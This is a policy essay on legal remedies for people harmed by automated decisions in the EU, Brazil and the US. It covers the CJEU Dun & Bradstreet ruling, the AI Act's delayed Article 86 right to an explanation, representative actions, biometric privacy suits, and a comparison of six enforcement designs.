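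The main case on explanations began when an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer, CK, a phone contract costing €10 a month. The company Dun & Bradstreet had automatically rated her a poor credit risk. She complained to the data protection authority, which is free to do, and it ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the score. The company challenged the order in court, citing trade secrets.

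CK won in October 2019, and the decision became final. According to the CJEU's judgment, the city of Vienna then refused to enforce it, although the company had given her no further information. She sued again, and the next court appointed an expert, who listed what she would need to check the score, including her own data, the formula, and the value the formula gave to each item. The court had good reason to want a check, because the information the company had given CK implied that her credit was very good.

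In February 2025, the CJEU ruled that an explanation of an automated decision must enable the person to understand and challenge it (*Automated credit assessment*, 2025). The company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, according to the central passage quoted by the blog datenschutz notizen, but it doesn't have to disclose the algorithm. If the company claims trade secrets, a court or authority can examine the material in private, according to Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. The CJEU also suggested that a company could show how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is close to the testing on corrected data that Freiesleben and colleagues recommend.

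CK went to court even though two years of the phone contract were worth only €240, less than the expected cost of suing. She could start with a free complaint, and presumably she cared about more than the phone. Her small claim produced a rule that binds courts across the EU, but the CJEU's answer came more than five years after she had won a final order. The rule also only entitles each person to ask, so the next customer with a bad score still has to request an explanation, understand it and then argue about the score.

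The EU may still change these rules. According to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*, the European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR on 19 November 2025. One would have made fully automated decisions easier to justify, but national governments appear to have dropped it from their first draft. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed the removal in *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), and *The Digital Omnibus*, also by EDRi, calls Article 22 one of the GDPR's key safeguards.

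EU governments agreed their joint position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They still have to negotiate with the European Parliament, whose members have proposed more than 1,000 amendments, according to the campaign site GDPR-OMNIBUS (*Data Privacy Ranking*). In the critical German report *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, Rudl (2026) expects the governments' position to cause arguments.

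The Commission also wanted to let companies refuse access requests that people make for purposes other than protecting their data. This would help companies against serial claimants like TC in *Brillen Rottler*, but it could also hurt a rejected job applicant who wants her file as evidence of discrimination, because discrimination is not strictly a data protection matter.

### Whether Article 86 of the AI Act applies yet

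Article 86 of the AI Act adds a second right to an explanation. It covers decisions that a deployer takes "on the basis of" a high-risk system's output, so unlike Article 22 it clearly includes decisions a person makes with a machine's help. CMS's *Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026), which Microsoft promoted, lists recruitment, credit scoring, education and access to essential services among the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III. Article 86 covers every category in the annex except critical infrastructure.

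To get an explanation under Article 86 of the EU AI Act, a person must believe that the decision harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights, and the decision must have legal or similarly serious effects. The deployer must then explain what part the system played and the main elements of the decision, according to the consolidated text in EduVerse's *Remedies and penalties*. The article applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right, so CK would still rely on the GDPR. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) compares the EU's right with Indian law and concludes that the EU's "now has content" while India has no such right.

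It is harder to establish whether anyone can use Article 86 today. Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date. A week before that date, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) took effect and postponed the main duties for Annex III systems, in Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, to 2 December 2027. The stated reasons were that technical standards were late and governments had been slow to set up national authorities. The regulation didn't postpone Article 86, which is in a different chapter.

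But Article 86 only concerns high-risk systems, and Article 6, which makes a system high-risk, is in the postponed part. The European Commission's *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025), a set of slides for national governments, explained that no system counts as high-risk while Article 6 does not apply, so Article 86 may be in force but has no practical effect. The slides described the proposal, but the final regulation has the same structure. The argument that a system is high-risk simply because its use appears in Annex III looks weak, because the annex only lists uses and Article 6 gives the list its effect. So a job applicant whom hiring software rejects this month almost certainly can't use Article 86, and will have to wait until December 2027.

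Many people will have to wait longer, because under the amended Article 111 the Act applies to high-risk systems already on the market before the new date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. The regulation's preamble extends this exemption to later copies of the same model. A bank could therefore install a credit-scoring system in 2029 and owe nobody an explanation under Article 86, provided that the supplier sold the first copy before December 2027 and has not significantly changed the design since. CMS reads the exemption as covering only the duties in Chapter III, but the article's wording refers to the whole Act. Systems meant for public authorities, such as welfare offices, must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, but there is no such deadline for the bank's system.

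EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by campaign groups, objects that the delay gives suppliers a reason to sell systems before the deadline. CMS's guide supports this objection by telling businesses that selling a single unit in time is a "strategically valuable opportunity". Suppliers justify the delay by saying they couldn't follow standards that didn't exist yet. That is reasonable, but it is a better argument for postponing the technical duties than for postponing explanations, which need no technical standard.

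### Complaints, fines and staff under the AI Act

Under Article 85 of the EU AI Act, anyone with reason to think that a company or public body has broken the Act can complain to the national market surveillance authority, which enforces it. The complainant doesn't have to be a victim, so a charity or a journalist can complain about a system that judged thousands of people without their knowledge, which isn't possible in a suit for a medicine.

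The AI Act requires the market surveillance authority to take complaints "into account" in its work, but doesn't oblige it to investigate any particular complaint or set a deadline for a reply. Under the stricter GDPR, a data protection authority must investigate a complaint as far as is appropriate and report on progress within three months, and the complainant can take it to court if it does neither. There is also little to complain about under the AI Act at the moment. According to the law firm Reed Smith, enforcement began in August 2026 only for the rules already in force, such as the banned practices and the duty to label some AI content.

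If an authority finds that a high-risk system threatens fundamental rights, it can order a correction even if the system is lawful, and the supplier must then correct every copy it has sold in the EU (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). One complaint could therefore lead to corrections in 27 countries. But the AI Act doesn't require deployers to reopen decisions that the faulty system has already influenced, so a woman it wrongly refused last year would have to apply again.

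The penalties for ignoring a request for an explanation are uncertain. Breaches on the Act's main list can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but Article 86, which covers these requests, isn't on that list. Each country sets its own penalties for other breaches and decides how far to fine public bodies, so a welfare office that ignores requests might pay nothing in one country and a large fine in another. However, the EU's AI Office can fine operators for any breach involving the systems it supervises, mainly those that run on a general-purpose model made by the same company.

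Few people will enforce the AI Act. The Commission estimated that the AI Office would need 53 full-time staff for its share, and that national governments would have needed 117 to do the same job, or about four per country. National authorities must supervise everything else. Article 87 protects employees who report breaches, which could be important because nobody outside an insurer or a welfare office could tell that it was sending its reviewers mainly to the files of likely complainants.

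### Liability rules and representative actions

In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made it easier for claimants to prove their cases. Courts could have ordered companies to hand over evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presumed that a company's fault caused the system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. People harmed by an automated decision therefore still depend on each country's ordinary rules on fault and evidence.

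A new Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, that companies put on the market from 9 December 2026. Manufacturers are liable for defective products even without fault, courts can order disclosure, and a judge may presume a defect if the technology makes it too hard to prove. But the directive covers only death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, not discrimination or purely financial loss. A patient injured because faulty software misread her scan could use it, but someone who lost a loan, a job or a benefit could not.

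The EU also has a law for representative actions, in which a qualified organisation sues on behalf of many affected people. Article 110 of the AI Act adds the Act to the laws these organisations can enforce, which already included the GDPR. EduVerse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* gives 27 July 2026 as the date this change applies from. An organisation can ask a court to stop an unlawful practice without signing up any consumers. For compensation, each country chooses whether consumers must opt in or are included unless they opt out.

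The law's main gap is that it covers only traders who harm consumers. A bank or an insurer is a trader, but a welfare office normally isn't, and a job applicant isn't a consumer. If the Idaho and Workday cases had arisen in Europe, the law would probably have helped neither group. The GDPR lets a non-profit organisation act for people who ask it to, and some countries go further.

### Brazil and Colorado

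Brazil's Senate passed AI bill 2338 of 2023 in December 2024 and sent it to the lower house. The Senate's version would give people affected by high-risk systems rights to an explanation, to contest a decision and to human review. They could enforce these rights before an authority or in court, individually or collectively. The judge would shift the burden of proof to the defendant if the system's workings made proof too difficult for the victim.

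This proposal would combine most of the options under discussion, in a country where judges' enforcement of a general right to health has already led to hundreds of thousands of suits. Its shift in the burden of proof favors claimants more than the 2024 criteria for medicines set by Brazil's Supreme Federal Court (STF), which put nearly all of the burden on the patient. The history of those criteria suggests that the courts would tighten the rule if claims became numerous. But public prosecutors could bring collective cases from the start, and judges in the sewage cases granted most of what prosecutors asked for.

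Colorado, by contrast, did not let individuals sue under its 2024 act on automated decisions, from which the rules due to apply from January 2027 derive. The act entitled people to learn the reasons for an unfavourable decision, correct wrong data and, where feasible, appeal to a human reviewer, but only the state's attorney general could enforce these duties. A loan applicant could complain to the bank and, if it ignored her, write to the attorney general.

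### The case for and against a private right of action

A private right of action lets the affected person, and not only a public authority, sue over a breach of a law. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that the EU's AI Act has none, and that enforcement falls almost entirely on the AI Office and national authorities. However, Article 85 leaves other remedies in national law intact, and organisations can now sue through representative actions. But if a deployer refuses to give someone an explanation under Article 86, that person has no clear way to get one through the courts.

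Illinois and Texas adopted similar laws on face scans and fingerprints at about the same time, but the laws differ in who can sue. The Illinois law, passed in 2008, lets anyone affected sue for $1,000 per violation, or $5,000 if the company acted intentionally or recklessly. In Texas, only the attorney general can sue.

Facebook users in Illinois sued in 2015 over software that recognised faces in photographs, and the company settled for $650 million. About 1.6 million people, just over a fifth of those eligible, claimed a share and got roughly $400 each. Texas brought the first case under its biometric privacy law in 2022, against Facebook's parent company, which agreed two years later to pay the state $1.4 billion.

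Private claimants acted seven years earlier than the public authority, and they were paid. In 2021 the company announced that it would shut down the face recognition system worldwide, which helped people outside Illinois, including those in Texas. It gave uncertainty about regulation as one reason, so the Illinois suit probably contributed to the decision. Still, the attorney general obtained more than twice as much money, and a state can spend it on people who would never have filed a claim.

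The best argument for a private right to sue is that public authorities often don't act. Governments were late to set up their AI Act authorities, and American agencies stopped bringing many civil rights and consumer cases in 2025. A regulator may also be reluctant to pursue its own government, as in Robodebt, where ministers conceded only after Deanna Amato sued. Private enforcement also depends less on who won the last election.

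The argument against letting individuals sue is partly about cost. In 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court held that each scan was a separate violation. The burger chain White Castle, which had used fingerprint scans for up to 9,500 workers, estimated that it could owe $17 billion, or about $1.8 million per worker. The next year, legislators limited claims to one payment per person. Here again a right became narrower after many people used it, as Ferraz predicted for health, though companies bore the cost rather than other patients.

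Fixed payments also attract serial claimants. The limits the Court of Justice set in *Brillen Rottler* protect companies fairly well, but having to show real harm makes small, genuine claims less worthwhile.

A different objection, drawn from health litigation, is that people who are able to sue get attention at other people's expense. It applies fully to a suit that asks a welfare office to review one file, but hardly at all to a suit that asks it to stop using an unlawful formula. What a judge can order when individuals win therefore matters more than whether they can sue. A private right to have a faulty system corrected would help other people more than a right to damages would, but few individuals would use it unless the loser had to pay their lawyers, because most of the benefit would go to strangers.

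### Six designs compared

Legislators can combine these elements in six main ways. Only the last is a remedy, and one of the others must establish the fault first.

| Design | Who has to act | Who benefits | Cost to the affected person | Check on serial claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual suits alone | Each affected person | The claimant | High without free help | Judges reject abusive claims one by one |
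| Individual suits that bind similar cases | One person first, then each of the others | Those who know of the ruling and use it | High for the first person, lower for the rest | One ruling can settle many copies |
| Representative actions | A qualified organisation | Everyone covered, or only those who join | Little | Few organisations qualify |
| Complaints that oblige a regulator to investigate patterns | Some complainants, then the regulator | Everyone the system judges | Almost none | Complaints bring no payment |
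| Duties and audits | The deployer and an auditor | Everyone the system judges | None | No claims to repeat |
| Automatic correction | The deployer, after someone proves the fault | Everyone the fault affected | None | No claims to repeat |

#### Individual suits, with and without binding effect

Individual suits can be very fast, as they were for most claimants in Rio Grande do Sul. Because the judge considers one person's circumstances, these suits are the right remedy for a mistake that affects nobody else, such as a bank confusing two customers. Free lawyers can make it possible for people with modest incomes to sue.

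The health evidence is mostly against relying on individual suits to correct faults that a system repeats. In 2003, even Colombia's nearly free tutela served mainly members of the better-off insurance plan. In the hypothetical welfare office, individual appeals left more than nine in ten errors uncorrected. Free lawyers would raise the poorer group's share of the corrections, but those lawyers would also need experts, whom Brazil's public defenders mostly did not need.

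A ruling that binds similar cases should do better, depending on what later claimants have to do. Costa Rica's HIV patients simply got their drugs once the official list included them, whereas Detroit's tenants had to raise their new defences themselves and rarely did. Suppose that a ruling against the welfare office lets anyone in the same position get paid by filling in a form, and that 40% of the better-off group and 20% of the poorer group do so. These invented rates would give 3,000 corrections instead of 680, and the better-off group's share would fall from 88% to 67%.

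Binding rulings can also hurt later claimants. Brazil's binding precedent on medicines now obliges judges to refuse most claims for unlisted drugs. If the first person to challenge an AI system loses because she has a poor expert, the ruling could defeat everyone who sues after her. An experienced deployer will also try to settle the strong cases before a judge decides them. Courts could avoid this by letting a ruling bind the deployer but not people who took no part in the case. Deployers would object that a single loss would then bind them, however many cases they had won. The objection is fair, but the deployer knows its own system and can fix it after the first serious complaint.

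Binding rulings also take longer. An interim order for a medicine takes days or weeks, while CK waited from 2019 to 2025 for a ruling on how her court should apply her right.

#### Representative actions

South Africa's nevirapine case, which no single woman had much reason to bring, is the strongest evidence from health litigation for representative actions. Many AI errors also give individuals little reason to sue, because each person's loss may be small.

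In the Brazilian sewage cases, by contrast, officials had fully carried out only about 4% of the orders that plaintiffs won. Correcting a formula is much easier than building a sewage system, so orders about AI would probably be carried out more often, at least where a deployer only has to stop using something.

Remedies reach many more people when no one has to sign up. Only about a fifth of those eligible claimed in the Facebook case, an even smaller share than registered for the second Robodebt settlement, whereas Idaho's order protected everyone automatically. But automatic inclusion makes the outcome less fair to each individual, because the court has to use averages or fixed sums. Individual assessment is slower, and it will add more than a year to the wait for some Robodebt victims.

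#### Complaints that oblige a regulator to look for patterns

Article 85 comes close to this design but does not oblige the authority to investigate. A stronger version would require an investigation once the authority had received a certain number of complaints about one system, say 50. This threshold would favour groups that complain more often. If 15% of better-off people who are wrongly refused complain, but only 2% of poorer people do, a fault would set off an investigation after affecting about 330 better-off people or 2,500 poorer people.

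The share of complaints that succeed would be a better trigger than the number of complaints. In traditional Medicare, for example, it would have pointed to equipment such as wheelchairs, where people rarely appealed but usually won when they did, and not to ambulance trips. The success rate would still miss systems that nobody complains about, so the authority should also check a random sample of files from people who never complained.

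Colombia's health ministry still counts tutelas, as the Constitutional Court ordered in T-760, but their number has not fallen, so counting complaints is not enough to reduce them. A duty to investigate is useful only if the regulator has enough staff and can order a correction.

Investigations are also slow, and the complainant may get nothing personally. Someone whose benefits stop this month needs the money before an authority finishes investigating the system, so this design can't replace a quick individual appeal.

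#### Duties and audits that need no claimant

The AI Act will require some deployers to assess how a high-risk system affects fundamental rights before they use it. The duty covers public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. Most private employers are exempt. EDRi and its partners are pleased that the 2026 amendments kept this duty but worry that deployers will just refer to their existing data protection paperwork.

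The Act also has a public register. A supplier can decide that a system in an Annex III area isn't high-risk, for example because it only does preparatory work, but not if the system profiles people. The supplier still has to register an exempted system, but under the 2026 regulation it no longer has to give its reasons for the exemption or list the countries where it sells the system. Outsiders can now find out that a supplier exempted a system, but not the details they need to judge whether it should have.

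Audits can find common faults in very little staff time. In the welfare office example, half of the 20,000 refusals were wrong, and the 850 appeals took 13,600 staff hours. Checking 100 refusals at random would take 100 hours and show that roughly half were wrong, without anyone having to complain. Complaints are still needed to find rare faults, because if only one refusal in 100 were wrong, a random sample of 100 would contain no errors 37% of the time.

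Cook County's new tax model is the best evidence for this design, because in Chicago it helped owners who never appealed. The health evidence is mixed. Nobody has to sue for a Conitec assessment, but the SUS has often been years late in delivering what Conitec endorsed. A duty that nobody can enforce can go unfulfilled, and Idaho's staff never checked how many budgets their tool had set too low. So audits need an outside auditor, or results that outsiders can see. The May 2026 ruling that let Workday keep its bias tests confidential makes outside scrutiny harder in the United States.

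#### Automatic correction for everyone affected

Under the last design, a deployer shown to use a faulty system must find everyone the fault affected, redo their cases and pay what it owes them, without anyone having to apply. Of the six designs, this one depends least on people's ability to claim.

Some of the largest gains in the health evidence came from rule changes. The main example is T-760, after which poorer Colombians gained equal benefits without having to sue. But insurers can still refuse covered care until a patient sues, so a rule change only helps if the organisation applies it.

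Automatic correction suits faults that are the same in every case, such as a formula that leaves out a type of income. It works badly when each case needs judgment or new evidence. When a hiring system has screened applicants unfairly, for example, the employer has usually filled the jobs and can't tell which of the rejected applicants it would have hired. A court may be able to offer the applicants only money or a new application round.

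Mass corrections can also harm people, as Robodebt did by taking money from them. A safe rule would therefore let a deployer apply corrections automatically only when they favour the person, and require a human to review each case before taking anything away. Idaho's settlement, which protects each person's highest past budget, roughly follows this principle. Some people then keep more than the rules would give them, and the state has to fund the difference.

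Someone still has to prove the fault through a lawsuit, complaint or audit. A deployer saves money by paying only the people who appealed, so it is unlikely to do more unless a court or regulator can order it to.
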